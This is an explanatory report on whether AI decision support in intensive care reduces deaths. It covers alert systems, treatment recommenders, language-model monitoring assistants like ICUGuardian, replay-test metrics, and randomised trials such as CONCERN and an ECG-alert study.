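# AI suggestions in intensive care: whether they reduce deaths, how to measure it, and how clinicians oversee them

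## What does AI decision support in an intensive care unit consist of?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may fail. Its staff watch each patient continuously and can use machines or drugs to stand in for a failing organ. For example, a ventilator does the work of breathing, a dialysis circuit cleans the blood, and an infusion keeps blood pressure up. Decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about one patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. A monitor that sounds when the oxygen level drops is a crude form. Newer systems learn patterns from the records of thousands of earlier patients. The newest use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a patient's record and write about it in ordinary prose.

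The two most important questions about AI decision support software are whether its advice saves lives and how anyone would know. Its effect on deaths is hard to measure because some ICU patients die whatever anyone does, others recover under quite different treatments, and the software can help only if a clinician reads its advice, believes it and acts on it.

### One patient with septic shock

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. Within hours she is confused, she passes little urine and her blood pressure has dropped. She has sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Because her circulation is also failing, doctors call it septic shock. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, estimates that sepsis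 causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths worldwide each year. Septic shock is the more lethal form. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock and found that between 28% and 44% died before leaving hospital, depending on the dataset.

In the ICU a thin tube in an artery shows her blood pressure beat by beat. Sensors track her heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. Nurses note urine output, alertness and every change of drug dose, and blood samples go to the laboratory for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and kidney function. The volume is considerable. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, worked with about 250,000 timed entries covering 317.5 patient-days, which comes to some 790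 entries per patient per day before anyone counts the free-text notes. (They chose eventful stays, so a quiet patient would generate fewer.)

Several decisions come up for almost every patient like her, and most have a time limit. The table draws on the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, which list the recommendations of a 69-member panel.

| Decision | The panel's advice | Certainty of the evidence |
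|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | At once, ideally within 1 hour of recognising shock | Very low |
| Fluid into a vein | At least 30 mL per kg in the first 3 hours (2.1 litres for her) | Low |
| Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure | Aim first for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg | Moderate |
| A second vasopressor | Add vasopressin if the dose of the first, norepinephrine, keeps climbing | Moderate |
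| Move to the ICU | Within 6 hours | Low |
| Ventilator settings, if her lungs become severely inflamed | Small breaths, 6 mL per kg | High |
| Goals of care | Discuss with patient or family within 72 hours | Low |

Most of these decisions come up more than once. The team adjusts fluid and vasopressor doses all night. For fluid beyond the first 2.1 litres, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach, depending on the patient and the hospital. If she is still on a ventilator a week later and no better, her doctors and family must decide whether to continue life support. They can use a time-limited trial, in which everyone agrees on a period of full treatment and then decides according to how she responds. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against doing this formally.

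The right-hand column of the table shows that only the ventilator setting rests on high-certainty evidence. Where nobody knows which treatment is better, researchers cannot check an AI suggestion against a known answer, but they can still test whether patients fare better when their clinicians receive the suggestions.

### Alerts, treatment recommenders and language models

An alert warns that a patient is at risk without recommending a response. Traditional early warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* notes that these scores capture the patient's current state but not whether the patient is improving or deteriorating. Machine learning models can use trends and combinations of measurements.

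One such model is a sepsis flag from the company Bayesian Health, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2026. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that it uses the complaint that brought the patient in, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures and medications. Innolitics' summary of the clearance, *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, lists 115 inputs and one output, a flag in the record that reads "Sepsis Risk High". In a population where about 3% had sepsis, 11.7% of the flags were correct. Random flags would have been correct about 3% of the time, so the flag is informative, but about 88 in every 100 flags are false.

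That device serves emergency departments and hospital admissions generally, so it would matter to our hypothetical patient mainly before she reached the ICU. Alerts built for the ICU can use more frequent measurements. The system in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* reads heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level every second. Its developers trained the models on nearly 628,000 hours of recordings from 1,702 ICU patients.

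A treatment recommender returns an action. Kalimouttou and colleagues built one for one row of the table, the decision to add vasopressin. Each hour, it takes fixed facts about the patient (age, weight, other illnesses, how sick she was at the start) and 14 updated measurements, and returns either "start vasopressin" or "do not start". They trained it with reinforcement learning. The program works through recorded hospital stays hour by hour, receives a numerical reward that combines survival with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ function and norepinephrine dose, and searches for the rule that would collect the most reward over a whole stay. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per hour, so an improvement a day away still counts for about 79% of an immediate one.

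The invented patient would probably get a second drug earlier under this rule. When Kalimouttou and colleagues ran the rule on the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, it recommended starting vasopressin in 87% of them, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31%, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37. The rule's inputs leave out the source of the infection and culture results, partly because clinicians may not have them yet.

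Language models can take in and return free text. ICUGuardian, built by Yang and colleagues, receives the structured record every hour, together with instructions that clinicians write in their own words. It returns alerts with written reasons and answers questions. It has five language-model components. One plans what to monitor, another keeps a running account of the patient's state, and the rest propose alerts, answer questions and write a summary every 12 hours. They can use 56 software tools and 12 clinical guidelines, and a fixed (non-AI) routine holds back repeat alerts about the same unresolved problem.

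In a replay of one recorded stay, a patient's mean arterial pressure rose from 64 to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient had been on norepinephrine earlier but was no longer on any vasopressor. ICUGuardian used the falling pressure and this drug history to warn that the patient might need norepinephrine again, 79 minutes before the recorded restart. A simple threshold alarm would also have sounded, but it would not have used the drug history. In another exchange, a physician asked about a sudden jump in heart rate, and ICUGuardian ranked possible causes and listed what to check, including the heart tracing and the source of infection.

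A language model generates text from statistical patterns in its training data, and *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* warns that its answers may be incomplete or wrong even when they look authoritative.

In practice the three kinds overlap, as ICUGuardian's alerts show. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined two of them in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*. A risk estimate alone gives a clinician little guidance about what to do for the individual patient, so they gave language models the estimate and a breakdown of which measurements had driven it, and the models turned these into readable advice.

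Most of this work has not been tested in real time. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024. Only 25 (2%) reached real-time testing or beyond, and none of the 30 that used generative models did. The review's search ended well before the newest systems appeared, but ICUGuardian has also run only on past records so far.

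### The chain from advice to survival

For a suggestion to save the invented patient's life, six things have to happen:

1. Her care contains an error or omission that someone can still correct.
2. The AI detects it.
3. A clinician reads the advice.
4. The clinician accepts it.
5. The team acts in time.
6. The action changes what happens to her.

De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* that better sepsis prediction has value only if it leads to timely treatment, better decisions and, ultimately, better outcomes. The benefit can be lost at any of these steps.

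Often the patient's care needs no correction. If a doctor ordered antibiotics twenty minutes after the patient arrived, an accurate alert at forty minutes is useless. In other cases, the infection may already be beyond treatment, so even good advice would not help.

Common early warning scores, which are among the older detection tools, often catch fewer than 25% of deteriorations among hospital inpatients, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. This is partly because staff enter vital signs late or inconsistently, and clinicians often notice subtle signs before the record shows them. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, add that developers usually build a model on tidy historical data, and its performance can drop when it runs on whatever the live record contains at that moment.

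Whether staff read the advice depends heavily on how useful earlier advice was. A nurse who has opened eight false alerts has some reason to put off opening the ninth. Pinsky and colleagues describe the balance between missed cases and false alarms as a persistent problem, with no single setting that suits every use. How the advice is presented also matters. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes sepsis alerts that go to the patient's own team with trend plots and a deadline for responding.

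The clinician then has to agree with the advice. The clearest figure on this comes from outside intensive care, from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model inside their record system. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers judged that the model's management advice matched local guidelines in 99% of 1,469 encounters, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some notes may have been unchanged because the clinician had already done what the model advised. Clinicians can also follow bad advice despite evidence against it (automation bias), which can harm the patient.

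Acting in time depends partly on logistics, such as preparing the drug, finding a vein and freeing up a bed, and software has no influence on most of this. The sepsis panel suggests starting vasopressors through an ordinary drip in the arm, because waiting for a line into a large central vein delays treatment.

Advocates of faster care often overlook whether it reduces deaths. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 872 emergency patients that tested a package of sepsis treatments intended for delivery within one hour. Patients got antibiotics 73 minutes sooner. The estimated relative reduction in deaths was 19%, but the uncertainty ranged from about half as many deaths to 39% more, so the trial didn't establish whether the faster care saved lives.

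Since all six links must hold, the losses multiply, which is one reason why a trial that counts deaths needs so many patients.

### Measuring an effect on deaths

Three measures describe a difference in death rates. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive care without AI advice and 300 of them die, while 1,000 comparable patients receive care with it and 270 die.

- Absolute risk reduction is the death rate without the advice minus the rate with it: 30% − 27% = 3 percentage points.
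- Relative risk is the rate with the advice divided by the rate without it: 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90, or 10% fewer deaths in relative terms.
- Number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction: 1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33.

The last figure means that one fewer patient dies for about every 33 treated with the advice. This is a number of patients, and software that reassesses everyone hourly could easily produce thousands of outputs for 33 of them.

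News reports tend to give the relative reduction in deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the Bayesian Health alerts, a relative risk of 0.82. The number of lives this would save depends on how many patients die without the alerts. If 40% die, the reduction is 7.2 percentage points, or one death fewer for every 14 patients. If 10% die, it is 1.8 points, or one fewer for every 56. It is also unclear what caused the difference. The patients who did better were those whose clinicians had confirmed the alert within three hours, and clinicians may confirm faster when the case is more obvious or the ward is less busy.

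## How good are language models' suggestions on intensive care cases?

Most tests of language models in intensive care use patients whose treatment is already over. Researchers give a model a written case or an old record and compare its suggestions with an answer key. The tests don't affect anyone's care, so they are safe and fairly cheap. They can show whether a model spots problems and proposes sensible responses. Models do very well on exam questions but less well on real records. They have the most trouble following a patient over several days without knowing what comes next.

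### From exam questions to real records

The highest scores come from exams. Physician's Weekly reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 93.3% of 1,181 multiple-choice questions at the level of the European intensive care diploma.

Textbook cases are a little harder. *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* tested DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on 29 cases from the Merck Manual, a medical reference work. The model scored 97.7% on the final diagnosis but 73.0% on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. In an ICU the early list often matters more, because clinicians have to start treatment before they have a final diagnosis.

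Scores drop further on real ICU records. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (2026) tested four models on 184 patients from one hospital in Shenzhen. Each model received records of the whole stay, including culture results and descriptions of tissue samples, after the researchers had deleted any text that stated the diagnosis. Three senior ICU specialists provided the correct diagnoses for comparison. Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model specialised for critical care, listed the correct diagnosis first in 64.1% of cases, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.1, 57.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 51.6% for Qwen3-32B.

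The researchers planned for enough patients to detect an 18-point difference, so the 5-point gap between Qiyuan and GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance. They also left out patients who died within 24 hours and cases the specialists could not agree on, which probably made the test easier.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis of Acutely and Critically*, found much higher accuracy at a hospital in Guangzhou, where DeepSeek-R1 named the correct main diagnosis in 86% of 200 emergency ICU admissions. Interns with two to three years' experience were correct in 68% of cases alone and 79% after reading DeepSeek's answer. R1 is older than V3.1, so the gap between 86% and 57% is probably not due to a better model. Differences in the mix of patients and the strictness of the grading are more likely explanations, and they make accuracy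 figures from different hospitals hard to compare.

The assisted interns would have done better by copying DeepSeek's diagnoses. They got at least 14 cases wrong that DeepSeek got right. They also averaged 7.0 minutes per patient, against 11.3 for interns working alone, even though they made their own diagnosis before reading DeepSeek's. Reading a second diagnosis should add time, so this result is weak evidence that DeepSeek makes interns faster.

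Outside intensive care, models have beaten physicians at diagnosis. A study in *Science* in April 2026 compared OpenAI's o1 with attending physicians on real emergency department cases, and o1 did better at every stage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians had already written up and tidied those cases, and that o1 was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor cannot afford to miss. In October 2026 Microsoft AI reported, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that its MAI-DxO system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The *Science* and Microsoft studies are mainly about diagnosis, but ICU staff often know the diagnosis on the first day and spend the next week adjusting the treatment.

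### Replaying a stay hour by hour

A replay test comes closer to that work. To test ICUGuardian, the monitoring assistant described earlier, Yang and colleagues replayed 100 stays from three American databases in one-hour steps, which gave 7,742 decision points. At each step, ICUGuardian could read only what the record held by then. They removed free-text notes and discharge diagnoses because these could reveal what happened later. A small leak remained because two of the databases date a laboratory result by when staff took the sample, so ICUGuardian may have had some results before the doctors did.

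The main test was whether ICUGuardian could warn that a patient needed a vasopressor, a ventilator, continuous dialysis or a blood product before staff started it. The records held 61 such starts. A warning counted if it came after the first sign of need, which physicians had confirmed, and before the treatment began. Three figures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of events that the system caught. ICUGuardian caught 48 of 61, or 78.7%.
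- Precision is the share of warnings that were right. ICUGuardian issued 271 alerts, which Yang and colleagues grouped into 214 episodes so that repeats about one problem counted once. Of these, 48 matched a treatment: 48 ÷ 214 = 22.4%.
- Alerts per detected event measures the burden on staff. It was 271 ÷ 48, or about 5.6.

Recall alone means little, because a system that sent every possible warning every hour would have perfect recall. The table compares ICUGuardian with five language models used on their own, rules based on treatment guidelines, and LightGBM, a conventional machine learning model.

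| System | Events caught (of 61) | Recall | Precision | Alerts | Alerts per detected event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICUGuardian (runs on Qwen3.5) | 48 | 78.7% | 22.4% | 271 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 25 | 41.0% | 10.1% | 876 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 33 | 54.1% | 12.2% | 483 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 38 | 62.3% | 11.6% | 3,253 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 33 | 54.1% | 14.0% | 951 | 28.8 |
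| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 19 | 31.1% | 10.1% | 499 | 26.3 |
| Guideline rules | 30 | 49.2% | 15.5% | 1,285 | 42.8 |
| LightGBM | 26 | 42.6% | 9.4% | 1,874 | 72.1 |

The first two rows use the same language model, so the difference between them comes from the software around it. The models working alone could keep notes if they chose to, but they lacked ICUGuardian's running record of the patient and its fixed routine for repeat alerts. When Yang and colleagues removed the running record and tested on 50 of the stays, recall fell from 84% to 52%. When they replaced the fixed routine with written instructions to the model, recall fell to 72% and alerts rose from 104 to 139. (Those 50 stays contained only 25 treatment starts, so each one is worth four percentage points.)

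In the full test, ICUGuardian produced 271 alerts, slightly less than one per patient per day, which a busy unit could probably tolerate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced about ten per patient per day. These figures exclude the separate alerts for deterioration.

Precision would probably be lower in an ordinary ICU, because Yang and colleagues deliberately favoured eventful stays. If treatment starts were half as common and the number of false episodes stayed at 166, ICUGuardian would have 24 correct episodes, and its precision would fall from 22% to about 13%.

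Some of the unmatched alerts may also have been right. Of the 271 alerts, 195 matched no eligible treatment start. In 128 of those 195 cases, the patient never received the treatment during the stay, but in 83 of the 128 a relevant measurement was abnormal at the time of the alert. Some patients may have recovered without the treatment, while others may have needed it and not received it, and we can't tell from the record which happened in each case.

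ICUGuardian also caught 97.6% of 206 single-measurement events, such as mean arterial pressure falling below 65. An alert counted even if it came as late as two hours after the event, so the system mostly had to detect a number that was already in the record. Recognising organ failure from several measurements at once was harder. ICUGuardian caught 71.4% of 175 such events, while the language models working alone caught between 6% and 22%.

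Three ICU physicians then reviewed the timing of 46 treatment alerts without knowing which times came from ICUGuardian. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, and the physicians found the timing acceptable in 82.6% of their assessments. On a five-point scale, they rated the alert times 3.70 and the actual treatment times 3.49, a difference that could be due to chance. All 46 alerts were for patients who did receive the treatment, so the physicians never reviewed alerts for untreated patients, which are the most likely to be false.

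The same physicians asked 207 questions of their own during replays and rated 93.7% of ICUGuardian's answers usable. Only 44% of the answers were usable as they stood, and that share ranged from 19% to 79% across physicians. The physicians flagged a possible safety problem in 2.4% of ICUGuardian's answers, compared with 8.2% for the same language model working alone.

### When the recorded care is a poor answer key

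The treatment test treated what the staff did as the correct answer. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Senior ICU physicians reviewed the complete records of 94 stays, including how each stay ended, and rated 2,196 actions by the original staff. They rated 72% of the actions as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful, so a model that imitated the staff perfectly would also repeat the potentially harmful ones.

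For 930 half-hour windows, the physicians also wrote down how the patient was doing, what to do next and what to avoid. Shen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B only the information available up to each window. The best set-up correctly classified the patient as improving, stable or deteriorating 46% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. With the complete record, Gemini agreed with the physicians almost perfectly, so it evidently had enough medical knowledge but had difficulty judging a patient before the outcome was clear.

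GPT-5.4 gave more complete but riskier advice when it had a structured memory of the whole stay. Its suggestions covered 53% of the actions the physicians wanted, compared with 40% when it worked from a few relevant excerpts of the record. But 47% of its suggestions matched something the physicians had warned against, up from 23% with the excerpts.

The alarming harmful rate of nearly half seems unreliable, because a program compared wording to decide whether a suggestion matched a forbidden action, and each set-up ran only once. For Gemini, removing any one of the memory's five parts cut the harmful rate from 30% to under 10%. It is surprising that such different changes all had such a large effect.

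About a third of GPT-5.4's 394 harmful suggestions in the memory set-up concerned blood pressure and circulation, and many others involved fluids, blood thinners, or ventilation and sedation. Shen and colleagues found that the models tended to recognise part of a condition and then propose the full standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it. For example, a model might suggest a large volume of fluid for a septic patient whose lungs are already filling with fluid.

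### Updating, false details and risk estimates

An assistant that runs every hour may receive its own earlier conclusions along with the new measurements. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, tested how this affects accuracy. Using the records of 2,000 ICU patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator, they asked Qwen3-8B at several points for the chance of ventilation within 24 hours. The model answered once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. Adding the previous assessment made the estimate worse in 46.2% of cases and better in 30.3%.

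Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 points. Strongly worsening breathing measurements raised the estimate by 45 points, but a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. An assistant with this bias would be slow to identify patients who no longer needed close watching. Warning the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong slightly increased the average error.

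All eight models in the study had the same basic problem, but they were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen3-8B did barely better than chance at the task itself. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it gave the higher risk to the right one about 54% of the time. Large models may update better, but Shen and colleagues also saw large models keep early interpretations after the evidence contradicted them. ICUGuardian's memory stores patient facts separately from past alerts, so that an old alert isn't later mistaken for a confirmed event.

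Errors can also enter through the record, for example when someone labels a blood sample with the wrong name. Sivanathan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted invented laboratory values, signs or diagnoses in a case. The answer built on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. Missing information also caused problems. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models flagged that a decision was not yet possible in 5.2% of cases with a full history, and in only 13.8% when four-fifths of the history was missing. Sivanathan and colleagues are arguing against AI that triages patients without a clinician, whereas an ICU doctor at the bedside has a better chance of noticing an implausible value.

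Numerical risk estimates need particular care because doctors may use them when discussing life support with a family. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 ICU patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. The model received 18 facts about each patient and was fairly good at ranking them by risk. Across pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 87% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional model trained on earlier patients.

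The percentages themselves were much less useful. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of death, GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly predicted death for about 115 of the 349 survivors with one wording of the request and about 216 with another. The worst version included examples only of patients who had died, which may have raised the estimates. The cut-off that best separated deaths from survivals lay between 74% and 88%, depending on the wording. A family told "70%" would reasonably take it as a seven-in-ten chance of death, which these estimates do not support.

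### How far the results apply to current models

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these tests. OpenAI has moved from GPT-4o, o1 and the GPT-5 models to GPT-6.2, Google from Gemini 3.1 to Gemini 4, Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to models such as Claude Fable 5.2, and DeepSeek from R1 and V3.1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3.5 has replaced the Qwen3 models. The newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The ICUGuardian results suggest that the surrounding software matters at least as much as the model, since Qwen3.5 with a good memory system beat GPT-5.5 without one. Better models would not remove the limits of replay testing, which come from the old records.

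### What a replay leaves out

Yang and colleagues used only stays of three to ten days, and for 64 of the 100 they replayed just the final 72 hours. Most of the replays therefore skip the first hours in the ICU. In those hours, the team treating the invented patient with septic shock must choose antibiotics, fluid and a first vasopressor, and a good suggestion might matter most. A replay also omits anything staff didn't write down, such as a patient's colour or a nurse's unease.

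In all 48 cases that ICUGuardian "caught", the doctors gave the treatment without its help, so it could at most have helped those patients get treated earlier. Patients who needed a treatment and never got it would have the most to gain from an alert, but the scoring counts such an alert as a false alarm.

Starting treatment earlier may not help either. The trial of one-hour sepsis treatment described above sped up antibiotics but did not establish that fewer patients died. Some patients with falling blood pressure recover with fluid alone, and giving them a vasopressor early adds risk without benefit.

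A replayed patient also never responds to the advice. Suppose that at 02:00 the invented patient's mean arterial pressure is 63 and an assistant suggests norepinephrine. Her doctors tried more fluid first and started norepinephrine at 06:00, so the replay scores the suggestion as correct and four hours early. If a doctor had followed it, her pressure would probably have risen within the hour, changing her later measurements and the assistant's next suggestions. She might have avoided kidney damage or spent the night on a drug she didn't need. The record can't show which, because nobody gave her norepinephrine until 06:00. Researchers can try to estimate the effect of earlier treatment statistically from similar patients, or they can run a trial in which only some clinicians receive the suggestions.

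## Have alerts and other computer advice reduced deaths in randomised trials?

A few randomised trials of computer advice have reported fewer deaths, but most have not, and in one the alerts may have done harm. These trials tested older kinds of software, mostly alerts. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' clinicians receive the advice. With enough patients, the groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a difference in deaths to the advice.

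Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for every randomised trial of real-time computer advice in adult ICUs up to November 2025. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved at least one process measure, which is roughly a measure of what clinicians did, such as how early they recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a treatment protocol. Only two trials reported fewer deaths.

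Munoz and colleagues describe those two systems as a sepsis prediction model and a machine learning early-warning system. These descriptions fit the systems tested in a 142-patient trial in San Francisco and in the CONCERN trial, which covered 60,893 hospital stays.

If CONCERN is one of the ten trials, the figure of 100,000 ICU patients is too high. CONCERN would supply about 60% of the review's patients, but only 21 of the 74 hospital units it ran in were ICUs, and the other 53 were ordinary wards. Even if every patient in the other nine trials was in an ICU, the number of ICU patients is probably closer to 50,000.

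The review's scope also excludes some better-known sepsis studies. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN as a trial on hospital wards. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) is a non-randomised comparison of emergency patients before and after a system called COMPOSER went live.

### CONCERN and the nurses' charts

A worried nurse behaves differently before the patient's numbers change much. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it every six. Another nurse might withhold a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Both actions show up in the record, but a busy doctor could easily miss them.

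CONCERN's model looks for these traces. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 24 hours and shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. Staff can click on the icon to see the reasons, but nothing interrupts them and they don't have to respond.

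The trial ran for a year at each of two American health systems between 2020 and 2022. Researchers randomly assigned whole units, not individual patients, to show the icon or not (cluster randomisation). *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 among 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch puts the number needed to treat at 250.

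These crude figures give a relative reduction of 42%, but the headline result was 35.6%. The headline result comes from a hazard ratio, which compares how fast deaths occur among patients still in hospital, while the crude figures compare deaths per stay. Stays were shorter with CONCERN (6.6 days on average, against 7.2), which left less time for deaths to occur in hospital. Dividing each death rate by the average length of stay lowers the reduction to about 37%, which accounts for most of the gap. Adjusting for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses, hospital system and time in an ICU moved the estimate only from 36.4% to 35.6% (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

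A bigger problem is that the trial did not count every death. Rossetti and colleagues counted only each patient's first bad event, so they left out deaths that followed sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to the ICU. Their totals support this. In the CONCERN group, 181 deaths, 123 arrests, 1,461 cases of sepsis, 505 ICU transfers and 30,754 live discharges add up to exactly the group's total of 33,024.

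Across both groups, 4,172 patients had one of the other events first, more than nine times the number of counted deaths. These patients were among the sickest in the trial, and probably accounted for many of the hospitals' deaths. If the invented patient with septic shock had fallen ill on a trial ward and died in the ICU, the trial would have counted her as a case of sepsis rather than a death. Unlike the usual in-hospital mortality, the 0.55% and 0.95% therefore exclude deaths that followed another event.

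This way of counting could make CONCERN look more effective than it was, because unexpected ICU transfers rose by 25% and some of the transferred patients presumably died later. But it can't easily explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 133 more deaths and about 58 fewer transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died in the ICU, more than half of the gap in deaths would remain.

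There are two other reasons for caution. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any other event. If a red icon prompted earlier conversations about such orders, some dying patients would not have been counted. The comparison group also included more ICUs (12, against 9 in the CONCERN group), and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences but not for how acutely ill patients were on arrival.

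The CONCERN trial is still the best evidence that a warning system can reduce deaths across a hospital, but it is much weaker evidence about patients already in an ICU.

### The San Francisco sepsis trial

The second positive trial took place entirely in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, between December 2016 and February 2017. An algorithm used vital signs and age to give each patient an hourly score from 0 to 100 for the risk of severe sepsis. If the score rose above 80, the system phoned the nurse in charge, who examined the patient and called a doctor if sepsis seemed likely. The comparison group had only the hospital's existing rule-based detector.

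Six of the 67 patients in the algorithm group died in hospital (9.0%), compared with 16 of 75 in the comparison group (21.3%). That is an absolute risk reduction of 12.4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 58%. Among the patients who received antibiotics, those in the algorithm group got them 2.8 hours earlier on average.

An effect this large would make the algorithm one of the most powerful treatments in intensive care, which is a good reason to doubt the result. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a reduction in deaths and are easier to pass than two-sided tests. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points. With two more deaths in the algorithm group, the result would not have been statistically significant even on the one-sided test.

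Small trials that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Suppose the algorithm cut deaths by 3 percentage points, from 21% to 18%. In repeated trials of this size, the measured reduction would average 3 points with a standard deviation of nearly 7, so some trials would show a large benefit and others would show harm. To pass the one-sided test, a trial would need to measure a reduction of about 11 points. Roughly one trial in nine would do so by luck, and all of those would overstate the effect more than threefold. If journals and readers mostly notice the significant trials, they will mostly see exaggerated results.

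The pattern of deaths also raises doubts, because half of the gap between the groups came from patients without a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, whom a sepsis alert would not obviously help. Among patients with the diagnosis, 3 of 22 died in the algorithm group and 8 of 20 in the comparison group. Among those without it, there were also 3 deaths in the algorithm group and 8 in the comparison group. The algorithm may have led staff to treat some infections before they became sepsis, or the comparison group may have been unlucky. Two of the trial's authors worked for Dascena, the company that made the algorithm, and the other three had received research funding from it.

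A larger ICU trial of a sepsis algorithm followed in Sweden. In *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, Sjövall and Persson (2022) randomised 305 patients, but their main aim was to measure the algorithm's accuracy. They ran it on every patient and hid its output in the usual-care group, so they could check its predictions without influencing those patients' care.

### Warnings from heart tracings

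The strongest trial result on deaths comes from patients who were mostly not in intensive care when they enrolled. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an AI that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. For patients in the alert group, the physician received the AI's report and a warning if the risk was high.

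Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, a difference of 0.7 percentage points or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result was barely statistically significant. Unlike CONCERN, the trial counted deaths from any cause over a fixed period, so it did not miss deaths because patients left hospital sooner or moved to the ICU earlier.

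Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. The cardiologist Topol, in *when medical ai is lifesaving*, reports an absolute difference of 7 lives saved per 100 patients in this group. Lin and colleagues report that about 10% of emergency patients and inpatients exceeded the alert threshold. A reduction of 7 percentage points in 10% of patients comes to 0.7 points overall, which matches the main result. If the warnings caused the difference, we would expect it to be concentrated in the patients who triggered them, so this pattern makes the finding more convincing than its wide confidence interval suggests.

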